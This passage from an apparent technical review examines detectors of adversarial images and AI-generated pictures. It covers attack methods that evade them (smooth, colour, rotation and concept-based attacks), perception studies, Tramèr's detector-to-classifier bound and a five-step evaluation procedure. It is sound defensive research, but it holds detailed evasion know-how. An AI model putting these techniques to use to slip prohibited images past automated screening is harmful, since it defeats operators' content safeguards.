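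Gushchin and colleagues also tested methods that average or vote over many noisy copies of the image. These methods mathematically guarantee that the quality class stays the same for any perturbation up to a certain L2 distance, which was about 0.2 on average. Changing every value by one grey level in one of their 512 by 384 pixel images produces an L2 distance of 3.0, so the guarantee covers only extremely faint changes. The methods are slow, so the tests used only 10 images per attack. Across all the defences they tested, they found none that worked in every scenario.

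### Reconstruction distance in detectors of AI-generated images

Reconstruction distance is now also used to detect generated images. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, which usually reproduces the generator's own images more accurately than it does photographs. AEROBLADE passes an image through this autoencoder and measures the LPIPS distance between input and output. A small distance suggests that the image is generated. Two later detectors, HFI and RDD, correct this distance for simple backgrounds, which are easy to reproduce whether or not the image is generated.

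Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked all three. These detectors have no separate classifier, so the attacker's only aim is to increase the reconstruction distance until a generated picture scores like a photograph. They tried one objective that directly increases the LPIPS distance between the image and its reconstruction, and another that moves the autoencoder's internal description of the image as far as possible from its starting point.

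On 300 generated images and 100 photographs, the AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. The attack also worked when the detector used a different autoencoder than the one the attacker targeted. Light JPEG compression weakened the attack slightly, but heavier compression damaged the detector more than it weakened the attack. Replacing LPIPS with mean squared error in the attacker's objective made the attack considerably less effective, though it still worked against most configurations.

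Demchenko and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but the evidence is mixed. At 3/255, the average SSIM between original and altered images was about 0.96, while the LPIPS distance was about 0.24 for the internal objective and 0.38 for the direct one. Goodfellow and colleagues' objection to network features suggests that LPIPS may exaggerate adversarial changes, and the study didn't include human ratings.

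These detectors are easier to attack than MagNet. The attacker has to make an image harder to reconstruct, which many kinds of disturbance will do. An attacker of MagNet has to keep the reconstruction distance low and also fool a classifier, which the 2017 attack on MagNet showed is possible.

RDD has an optional second score, which measures how well the generator's diffusion model can restore a noisy version of the image's internal description. On 100 images from the Midjourney generator, this score detected altered images better as the attack grew stronger, and including it made RDD more robust. The benefit was large against the internal objective and much smaller against the direct one. Neither objective included the second score, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker targeted both scores.

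## Testing against changes the metric does not register

A detector's score measures only some properties of an image. A change that leaves those properties alone can fool the classifier without raising the score, so an attacker can sometimes evade a detector without trying to, or even knowing that it exists.

### Smooth changes

Many detectors look for fine-grained noise because standard attacks produce it. *FeatureLens* (2025), for example, computes 51 features of an image, including nine that describe its frequencies (how quickly brightness varies across the image) and 39 that describe its gradients. The method assumes that perturbations tend to amplify high frequencies, which is reasonable for attacks that change each pixel separately. But Guo and Frank (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, found many adversarial perturbations among smooth patterns too, and expected these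 to get past defences that filter out fine detail.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested smooth perturbations against the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Each defence cleans up an image before passing it to a classifier trained on adversarial examples. To make the perturbations smooth, the researchers used the discrete cosine transform, which writes a picture as a sum of waves, and kept only the lowest-frequency waves. They attacked 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255, without taking the clean-up step into account. The smooth perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones, and the winning defence, a trained noise remover, gave no protection against them. None of the four defences was a detector, but a detector that looks for noise also relies on perturbations being noisy.

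Sharma and colleagues' images had 299 waves in each direction. If the waves a perturbation keeps are equally strong on average, keeping only the slowest 128 in each direction gives it 28% of the gradient energy of random noise with the same L2 distance. The figure is 7% with 64 waves and 2% with 32. The FGSM attack raised the score of Corbino's peppers image from 0.0229 to 0.0937. Smooth perturbations with the same L2 distance would raise it to about 0.042, 0.028 or 0.024 with 128, 64 or 32 waves. Corbino doesn't report whether the sine wave that left the score almost unchanged also fooled the classifier.

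Sharma and colleagues found that smooth perturbations were less effective than unrestricted ones against an ordinary classifier that the attacker could fully inspect. People could also see the smooth perturbations at 16/255. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) argues that low-frequency attacks are inherently inefficient, because the changes that most increase the classifier's error conflict with keeping the image smooth. This argument treats the network as locally linear. Even if the argument holds generally, an attacker can compensate with a larger perturbation, provided nothing else limits its size.

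Some attackers smooth their perturbations for other reasons. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) does so to help attacks transfer to commercial models whose internals are hidden. At each step, the attack multiplies each frequency component of the gradient by $(1-d)^p$, where $d$ runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. It then uses only the sign of the filtered gradient, which reintroduces some sharp changes between pixels. Its perturbations would probably still contain less fine noise than those of ordinary PGD.

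### Shifts, rotations and colour changes

Shifting the peppers picture sideways by one pixel makes no noticeable difference to a viewer, but it changes the pixel values by a root mean square of about 12 grey levels, assuming an average squared brightness of 0.2 and similar detail in both directions. This is more than the 8 grey levels of a full 8/255 attack, yet the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same except at the border.

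The next table compares this shift with other changes. Corbino measured the 4.09, and the other figures are estimates.

| Change to the peppers | PSNR | Gradient energy relative to clean |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM at 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 4.09 |
| Smooth perturbation with the same L2, slowest 32 of 299 waves | 24.0 dB | 1.06 |
| Red raised by 0.10 and green lowered by 0.051 | 23.8 dB | 1.00 |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.4 dB | 1.00 |
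| Every value 10% darker | 27.0 dB | 1.00 |

The colour change does not affect the score because Corbino's detector works in greyscale, where the extra red and the missing green cancel out. Natural scene statistics have a similar weakness because their local normalisation removes any uniform change in brightness or contrast.

Rotation can even lower the score, because it smooths the picture slightly. The new pixel positions fall between the old ones, so the software averages neighbouring values.

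Most small shifts and rotations don't change the classifier's label, so the attacker has to find one that does. A rotation and a shift together involve only three numbers, so the attacker can try many combinations. Feature squeezing might catch some of the resulting images if their wrong labels are unstable, but its squeezers don't turn a rotated picture upright or restore its colours.

### What people notice

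A designer might hope that an image quality metric would catch any change a person can see, and early evidence was encouraging for some metrics. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six gradient attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs. Eighteen people saw each of the 360 results beside its original and rated how visible the change was.

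The researchers concluded that L0, L2 and L-infinity are unsuitable measures of visible change. This is fair for L-infinity, whose rank correlation with the ratings was only 0.645. But L0 reached 0.915 and L2 reached 0.958, which equalled PSNR and slightly exceeded SSIM's 0.939, while the best metric reached 0.973. All six attacks added noise, at strengths ranging from invisible to very annoying, so almost any measure of size would have correlated fairly well with the ratings.

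In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) studied unrestricted attacks, which do not limit the distance between the original and altered pixels. Three of the six attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours parts of it with a neural network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours each region using colours from a collection of real scenes. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, which generate pictures from noise step by step.

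The researchers attacked 2,966 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier labelled correctly. The classifier had been trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. They then recruited 346 people who passed checks of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, without seeing matched pairs, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). This produced 17,300 ratings of real photographs and 17,300 of altered ones.

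An attack counted as imperceptible only if its average rating was within 0.2 of the average for real photographs. The researchers used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the two averages are close. An ordinary significance test could miss a real difference because the study was too small.

The table shows the results, including the full-reference metric that best matched human judgments on each attack. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated the altered images as modified.

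| Attack | Photographs it succeeded on | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Best metric's rank correlation | Caught by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 0.46 (TOPIQ) | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 0.17 (PieAPP) | 90.2% |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 0.15 (PSNR) | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 0.27 (TOPIQ) | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.10 (TOPIQ) | 29.5% |
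| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 0.14 (TOPIQ) | 61.4% |

None of the attacks was imperceptible. AdvPP was the most convincing, but its images still scored 1.1 points below real photographs, and it fooled the classifier in only 8.1% of attempts. The robust classifier forced the attacks to make larger changes, which may have made the images look worse. Participants were also looking for alterations, which people don't normally do.

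The correlations for the 15 full-reference metrics, which compare an image with its original, are much lower than in the 2019 study. Even TOPIQ, the most consistent, had a slightly negative correlation for cAdv. The correlations are lower partly because participants judged whether a single image looked real, and an image can differ greatly from its original and still look real. Each attack also ran at only one setting, whereas the earlier study used a wide range of strengths, which raised its correlations.

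Noisy ratings are another likely cause. The NCF images had fewer than two ratings each on average, so even an excellent metric would correlate poorly with those ratings. Noise can't explain the AdvPP result, though, because those images had about ten ratings each and the best correlation was still only 0.10.

Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the attacks by combining eight automatic measures, seven of which compare whole sets of images. NCF came first, although people found it the least convincing. The researchers call the ranking almost the opposite of the human one, but its rank correlation with the average human ratings is about −0.55, based on only six attacks. The number of images may also have affected the ranking. NCF produced about 2,700 successful images and AdvPP only 241, and some of these measures tend to give larger differences for smaller sets.

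Of the methods in the study, GPT-4o is closest to a usable detector, because it rated each image without access to the original. It rated 95.8% of real photographs as real, so its false-positive rate was at most 4.2%. It caught about nine in ten images from four of the attacks but missed most of the AdvPP images, though newer models may do better.

### New pictures of the same object

An attacker with an image generator doesn't need to alter a photograph at all. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, start from several pictures of one object, such as a particular corgi. They then generate a new picture of it, perhaps in another pose or place, that the classifier mislabels. The method samples images from

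$$p(x)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{dis}}(x\mid C)\,p_{\mathrm{vic}}(x\mid t).$$

The first factor comes from a diffusion model trained on pictures of the object $C$, and is high for images that resemble those pictures. The second is high when the classifier gives the wrong label $t$. More images score high on both factors, and they are easier to find, when the diffusion model is trained on many poses and backgrounds instead of a single photograph. The resulting image has no original, so a detector has no perturbation $\delta$ to estimate.

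The researchers used 26 objects and 30 wrong labels, which gave 780 images per method. Five annotators judged whether each image showed the same object as the original. The table also gives three of the seven no-reference quality scores, where higher means better. ProbAttack is the method that Fazlija and colleagues call AdvPP. The conservative and aggressive versions differ in whether they prefer candidates with low or high confidence in the wrong label.

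| Images | Judged the same item | HyperIQA | NIMA | TReS | Got the chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.726 | 4.56 | 93.2 | – |
| NCF | 0.19 | 0.508 | 3.79 | 64.7 | 1.2% |
| ACA | 0.28 | 0.646 | 4.45 | 85.8 | 6.0% |
| DiffAttack | 0.76 | 0.555 | 4.06 | 74.1 | 84.2% |
| ProbAttack | 0.80 | 0.668 | 4.52 | 84.3 | 59.2% |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 0.88 | 0.681 | 4.74 | 88.1 | 97.8% |
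| Concept-based, conservative | 0.97 | 0.695 | 4.76 | 90.4 | 97.8% |

Quality and similarity don't always go together. ACA scored higher than DiffAttack on six of the seven quality metrics, although annotators recognised the item in its images far less often. A no-reference metric can give a high rating even if the picture now shows something else.

Automatic similarity scores can also differ from human judgments. CLIP, a network that compares the content of images, scored NCF's images as the closest to the originals of any attack, but people rated them the least similar. This is partly because annotators were told to answer "no" if a clear colour difference affected recognition.

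Zhang and colleagues report average quality scores but not their spread, so the detection rates are unknown. Feng and Cai found a standard deviation close to 0.1 for their own quality rating on clean photographs. If HyperIQA scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every group, the AUC would be about 0.94 for NCF but only 0.59 for the conservative concept-based images. NIMA would do worse, because it rated the concept-based images above clean photographs on average, as did one version of another metric, MUSIQ. Both metrics were trained on ratings of how attractive photographs are, which may favour a generated picture with a pleasant background.

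Four of the attacks also appear in SCOOTER, and four of the seven quality metrics rank them in the same order as SCOOTER's participants did. The other three metrics each swap one neighbouring pair. This is weak evidence, since the studies used different photographs and different versions of the classifier, but it suggests that no-reference metrics can pick up some of what makes an image look artificial. If so, they would work best against crude attacks and become less useful as generators improve.

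The concept-based attack needs access to the classifier it targets. When images were made to fool ResNet-50, no other classifier gave the chosen wrong label to more than 2.8% of them. Preparing the generator takes about eight hours per object on a high-end graphics processor, but the attacker can then make many images with it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using detectors of AI-generated images as a countermeasure. That may work against an attacker who ignores them, but Demchenko and colleagues' attacks defeated three such detectors based on reconstruction distance. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) also finds that attacks reduce the accuracy of reconstruction-based detectors nearly to chance, and that two standard defences don't prevent this. Even a reliable detector would reject the harmless generated pictures that many services allow.

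### Photographs with no perturbation

A classifier also mislabels some ordinary photographs. Fazlija and colleagues exclude these from their definition of an adversarial example, because otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving an image unchanged. The exclusion makes sense when comparing attacks, but an operator still gets a wrong label for those photographs.

Such errors occur in their data even on easy pictures. They had selected the 2,966 photographs because each showed a single ImageNet object, had no obvious modifications, and was labelled correctly with high confidence by the robust ResNet-50. An ordinary ResNet-50 still got 1.1% of them wrong, or about 33 photographs.

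Unaltered photographs that the classifier mislabels contain no traces of tampering for a detector to find. If the detector rejects 5% of them, the same rate as for other clean images, about 1 photograph in 95 will be both mislabelled and accepted. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could search a photo collection for such a picture and submit it unchanged. Finding one with a particular wrong label would take much longer.

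In the earlier example of a million submissions with 100 attacks, a 1.1% error rate would let through about 10,500 ordinary photographs with wrong labels, more than 100 times the number of attacks. A score that uses the classifier's confidence may catch more of these errors, since classifiers are often less certain when they are wrong. But a test that counts every rejected clean image as a false positive would count these catches as mistakes.

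### Whether the detector should have to catch them

Designers can reply that they built the detector for small perturbations, so rotated or generated images are outside its scope. This defence is fair if they made a specific claim. For example, a recoloured photograph doesn't disprove the claim that a detector catches L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255.

It is also fair when the attacker really is limited to small changes. For example, someone who tampers with a hospital scan on its way to a doctor can't replace it with a scan of another body part, because the doctor would notice. The same applies if a person compares every image with a trusted original.

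An operator can't rely on this reply when users choose what to upload. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone advertising a banned weapon on a website that screens pictures automatically. The seller needs buyers to recognise the exact model but doesn't care about the background or the distance from any earlier photograph. The picture can also look edited, so SCOOTER's finding that people notice these attacks is little help unless a person checks the advertisement.

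Face recognition has a similar problem. *StyleAT* (2026) studies attacks that use generative models to edit a face in small, meaningful ways until the system misidentifies it. According to the paper, deepfake detectors may not stop these attacks because they often work poorly on images from unfamiliar generators, and an attacker with full access can evade them. An operator who accepts photographs from users would therefore need to test the classifier and detector together on edited, generated and ordinary pictures, and count every misclassified image that the detector misses.

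## Checking a claim that a detector is robust

A detector can survive an adaptive attack because the attack was weak, and readers rarely have time to build a stronger one. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) provides a check that needs only the published numbers. The check converts a claim about a detector into a claim about a robust classifier, and researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors.

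### Turning a detector into a classifier

Treat the classifier and detector as one system $F$. It returns the classifier's label if the score is at or below the threshold, and otherwise returns $\bot$, meaning "rejected". For a classifier $H$ that can't reject anything, the robust risk at distance $\epsilon$ is the share of images that some allowed perturbation turns into an error:

$$R_\epsilon(H)=\Pr\big[\,\exists\,\hat x:\ d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon,\ H(\hat x)\ne y\,\big].$$

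For a system that can reject images, the corresponding risk is

$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\epsilon(F)=\Pr\big[\,F(x)\ne y\ \text{ or }\ \exists\,\hat x:\ d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon,\ F(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\,\big].$$

$F$ succeeds on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. Rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, so a detector can't do well by rejecting everything. Robust accuracy is one minus the risk.

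Tramèr proves that if $F$ has a robust risk of $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$, there is a classifier $H$ with a robust risk of at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given an image $\hat x$, $H$ works as follows:

1. If $F$ accepts $\hat x$, return the label that $F$ gives it.
2. If $F$ rejects $\hat x$, search for any image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that $F$ accepts, and return the label of $x'$.
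3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, take a clean image $x$ on which $F$ succeeds, and let an attacker move it to some $\hat x$ no more than $\epsilon/2$ away. If $F$ accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $F$ rejects $\hat x$, the search can't come up empty, because $F$ accepts $x$ itself and $x$ is close enough to count. The search may find a different image $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

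$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon.$$

Every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ that $F$ accepts has the correct label, so $H$ returns the correct label too. $H$ can therefore fail only on images where $F$ also fails. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. Mean squared error doesn't obey it. Raising one value by 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.01, but doing so twice gives 0.04, which is more than the two steps' total of 0.02. A designer who sets the distortion limit as a PSNR can convert it to L2 first. Halving the L2 distance raises the PSNR by 6 dB, so a detector that is robust to all changes with a PSNR of at least 40 dB implies a classifier that is robust to all changes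 with a PSNR of at least 46 dB.

### A worked example

Tramèr imagines a paper claiming that a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. If the claim were true, the theorem would imply that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best classifier he knew of trained without external data reached about 79%, which is 11 percentage points less.

Classifiers have improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% at 8/255. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those figures, and a straight line between them gives about 84%. The imaginary detector would then be about 6 points ahead of the best classifier. The comparison with Tramèr's figure isn't exact, because the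 leaderboard also admits models trained on extra data.

A detector tested at 16/255 can be compared directly with the classifiers on the leaderboard, because half its budget is 8/255, the budget used there. A reported robust accuracy above 75.28% on CIFAR-10 implies a more robust classifier than any on the leaderboard.

That doesn't prove the claim false, because the classifier $H$ may be impossible to run. At 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine grey levels, so $H$ would have about $10^{2931}$ candidates to search. Someone could therefore accept the detector's result and reply that robust classification is easier with unlimited computing.

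Tramèr doubts this. $H$ uses the detector as it stands and needs no further training data, and several studies suggest that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on adversarial examples can resist attacks on 100% of their training images, but they do much worse on new ones. A detector that implies a record-breaking classifier would have narrowed this gap without more data. He grants that nobody has proved extra computing can't help.

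The theorem also doesn't show that detection is impossible, and it doesn't provide an efficient classifier. The reverse construction turns a robust classifier into a detector with twice the perturbation budget by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. Applied to the best leaderboard model, it would give a detector with 75.28% robust accuracy at 16/255. But this detector would reject at least 18% of clean images, because the model labels them correctly but an attack at 8/255 can change the label.

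### What 14 published detectors imply

Most papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy with rejection. Tramèr estimates it from a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of attacks missed (FNR) and the classifier's ordinary error rate $R$:

$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\epsilon\le \mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}+R.$$

For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had a false-positive rate of 20% on CIFAR-10 and missed 19% of adaptive attacks at an L2 budget of 4.0. The classifier's error rate was 5%. These three rates add up to 44%, so the risk is at most 44% and the robust accuracy is at least 56%. At half that budget, the best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of only 10%. He couldn't do this calculation for papers that report only an AUC.

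The table shows six of the 14 detectors. They are Raghuram and colleagues' design, two detectors from earlier in the report, and the detectors of Yin and colleagues (2020), Yu and colleagues (2019), and Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019).

| Detector | Images | Budget | Robust accuracy implied by the paper | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Squeezing* | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
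| *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L-infinity, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than the state of the art. Tramèr describes the implied robustness as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of the 12 but not for Yu and colleagues' detector, where the comparison is 7% against 5%. He also treats results on a few fixed attacks as claims about every possible attack. Some of the designers may not have intended such claims, but readers tend to take the results that way.

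A detector can pass this check and still be useless. Roth and colleagues' result looks modest compared with those of the best classifiers, but an adaptive attack later evaded their detector completely. The check can flag a suspicious claim, but finding out whether a detector works requires attacking it.

### A test in five steps

That attack comes from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, including some detectors, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all of these defences had already been tested against adaptive attacks in their original papers. The failures suggest what a sound test should include, and in what order.

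The designer should state the threat model, which covers the distance measure, the distortion budget and what the attacker knows, and then test the detector with attacks that suit that threat model. One of the thirteen papers claimed robustness under L-infinity, but its evaluation included several attacks that minimise L2. This mismatch makes a defence look stronger than it is.

The designer should **fix the false-positive rate** by setting the threshold on clean images and keeping it unchanged during the attack. The designer should also report the classifier's error rate on clean images so readers can apply Tramèr's bound.

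**One check is to attack the classifier and detector together.** Roth and colleagues' detector adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's raw scores shift too much in favour of another class. It easily catches ordinary attacks. Carlini-Wagner stops so close to the decision boundary that noise undoes the change in label, while PGD produces a wrong label with abnormally high confidence.

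Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing a clean image of another class and making the altered image's raw scores match those of the clean image. The detector was reported to catch 71.4% of attacks at a distortion size of 8/255, but it caught 17% of these, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged the attack over many noise samples, the detector caught none.

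An adaptive attack can also optimize the wrong objective. Yin and colleagues' system uses a separate detector for each class, and an attacker has to fool only the detector for the class the classifier predicts. The original attack wasted some of its budget by optimizing for higher scores from all the wrong classes' detectors.

A detector that relies on randomness needs a further test, because an attacker may be able to resubmit the same image until the detector accepts it. One of the thirteen defences misclassified even clean MNIST digits 5% to 10% of the time by chance.

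**Success should rise with the budget.** Every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the best possible attack can't do worse at the larger budget. If the measured success rate falls, the attack is failing to find adversarial images that exist. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the picture with a clean one from another class, so success should reach 100%. Running the attack for longer should make little difference. For Yin and colleagues' detectors, doubling the steps and adding ten random restarts lowered robust accuracy by only one more point.

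Detector scores that are flat or jump suddenly need extra care, because their gradients may not guide an attack well. Pixel counts and rounded colour values both have such jumps. One defence deliberately used a discontinuous network to make gradients less useful to attackers, and its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack for the version trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging gradients from 20,000 noisy copies of each image.

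Publishing the code helps others check a claim that a detector is robust. Hu and colleagues (2019) designed a detector that counts how many PGD steps it takes to change an image's label. Their code left out the sign operation that L-infinity PGD normally uses, in both the detector and the attacks they tested. Two versions of the attack that usually perform alike had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, which led Tramèr and colleagues to the error, but they could not have found it from the paper alone.

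No program can run the whole procedure automatically. AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, doesn't apply directly to many detectors. Tramèr and colleagues also warn against reusing an adaptive attack from an earlier paper, because it's always possible to build a weak defence that stops one particular attack.

### Three recent detectors

The only test of Corbino's gradient-energy detector (2026) skipped most of these steps, because it used one photograph and didn't include an attack on the score. Such an attack would be fairly easy to run, because the score is a ratio of two smooth functions of the pixels and has a simple gradient. A designer could set the threshold on a few thousand photographs, then run the joint attack at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255.

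Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) don't report a false-positive rate for their feature-similarity detector, so their detection rate of 80.28% at 8/255 can't be converted into a robust accuracy. Even with no false positives and a perfect classifier, Tramèr's bound would give a robust accuracy of 80.28%, which is below the likely accuracy of the best classifier at 4/255. The claim is therefore plausible, but the detection rate was measured against AutoPGD, a standard attack, so an operator can't use it to predict how the detector would do against an attack on the feature similarity.

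Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) didn't set their detector for medical scans to a fixed false-positive rate, so its detection rates on different kinds of scan aren't comparable. Like Roth and colleagues' detector, it relies on added noise, so the obvious attack to try is an adversarial scan whose raw scores match those of a clean scan with a different diagnosis.

### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

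If an adaptive attack bypasses a detector, the designer can add the resulting images to the training data, retrain the detector and attack it again. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) do this with RADAR in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. Their detectors are neural networks that take pixels as input and label each image clean or adversarial. Each training step uses the orthogonal attack from Bryniarski and colleagues to search for images that fool both the classifier and the current detector, then trains the detector to flag them while leaving the classifier unchanged.

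Before this training, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on ordinary PGD images at 16/255. Against the two adaptive attacks, most had an AUC of 0.00, so the altered images scored as less suspicious than clean ones. The training had a large effect on CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over six network designs, with the success rate measured at 5% false positives.

| Attack | AUC before | AUC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
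|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| Selective | 0.12 | 0.98 | 85% | 2% |

Tramèr's check gives reason to doubt these numbers. With the VGG-13 design, the classifier labelled 94.21% of clean images correctly, and neither adaptive attack had measurable success. Subtracting the 5% of false positives leaves a robust accuracy of at least 89% at 16/255. If so, Tramèr's result implies that a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists, which is nearly 14 percentage points above the best model on RobustBench.

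The results also fail the budget test. Lapid and colleagues report that the attacks generally became less successful as the budget grew, and present this as better detection. The orthogonal attack's success rate reached 17% against one detector at a smaller budget, but was no more than 5% against any CIFAR-10 or ImageNet detector at 16/255. Every image allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at 16/255, so the attack at 16/255 must have missed many images that evade the detector.

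One possible cause is the step size. Lapid and colleagues used steps of 0.03, almost half the budget of 16/255. Steps that large tend to push values to the edges of the allowed range, and the detector may have learned to recognise that pattern instead of adversarial images in general. They also found that the attacker's loss stopped improving early at a high value, which they took as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the search got stuck. Smaller steps, random restarts and a search that doesn't use the detector's gradient would help tell these explanations apart.

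Lapid and colleagues say that the method avoids the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy because it doesn't alter the classifier. But at this threshold the detector rejects 5% of clean images, and an operator has to count those rejections against the method.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked two versions of Yin and colleagues' detectors, which were also trained on adversarial examples. At 5% false positives and a budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for the other. The better version was still worse than a classifier trained on PGD images in the usual way. But it kept far more accuracy than most of the defences Tramèr and colleagues attacked, and they doubt that another attack would lower it much further. Training against attacks can therefore make a detector harder to evade, though the gain here was smaller than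 Yin and colleagues had measured.

### Combining detectors with opposite weaknesses

A designer can also pair a detector that catches faint changes with one that catches large changes. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) starts with a detector that attacks each submitted image, counts the steps needed to change its label, and treats a low count as suspicious. A standard attack usually stops just past the decision boundary, so a second attack can quickly push the image back across it. A clean image tends to lie further from the boundary and takes more steps.

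An attacker can raise the count by pushing the image further into the wrong class. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker does this by increasing the confidence setting $\kappa$. Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 6 had the following average effect.

| Images | Steps to change the label, $\kappa=0$ | Steps, $\kappa=6$ | L2 distance, $\kappa=0$ | L2 distance, $\kappa=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 31.29 | 1.71 | 2.32 |
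| CIFAR-10 | 1.37 | 24.47 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

The extra distortion should make the image easier for a distance-based detector to catch. On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues combined the step counter with MagNet's autoencoder, which rejects images that lie far from their reconstructions. The step counter alone caught every attack up to $\kappa=15$ and missed about 3% at $\kappa=20$. The autoencoder alone missed about 21% at $\kappa=0$ and none at $\kappa=20$. Together they cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%.

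For CIFAR-10, they combined the step counter with a classifier trained on PGD images. Attacks at $\kappa=0$ fooled this classifier 72% of the time, but the step counter detected all of them. Higher values of $\kappa$ made the attack harder to complete within an L2 budget of 1.6, and the attacker's success rate never exceeded 3%.

These tests vary only one setting of one attack. They don't include the autoencoder's reconstruction distance in the attacker's objective, so the attacker doesn't try to keep that distance low. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed MagNet on MNIST with an average L2 distance of only 2.25. A proper test would combine Carlini and Wagner's objective with a high confidence setting.

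The 0% attack success rate on MNIST is also hard to believe with an L2 budget of 8.4. Tramèr notes that 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, and the same is probably true of 8.4. An attacker could then replace a "1" with a genuine "7", and a usable detector would have to accept most such images. An attack that always fails at this budget is therefore too weak to measure robustness.

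Zhao and colleagues considered attacking the step count directly but dismissed this as infeasible because the count has no gradient and each attempt would require running another attack. Tramèr and colleagues had already beaten Hu and colleagues' step-counting detector without a gradient for the count. That detector rejects an image if noise changes the classifier's predictions too much or if changing the image's label takes too many steps. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial image, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector detected none of the images. The lack of a gradient therefore doesn't protect Zhao and colleagues' detector, although the attack would need changes because that detector flags low counts instead of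 high ones.

### Proving that no attack exists

Formal verification avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving that no perturbation within the budget can succeed. For a detector, this means proving that the system rejects or correctly labels every altered image within the budget. Even a small photograph has too many possible alterations to check one by one, so practical methods calculate limits on how much a network's outputs can change. Those limits may be too loose to prove that an image is safe even when it is.

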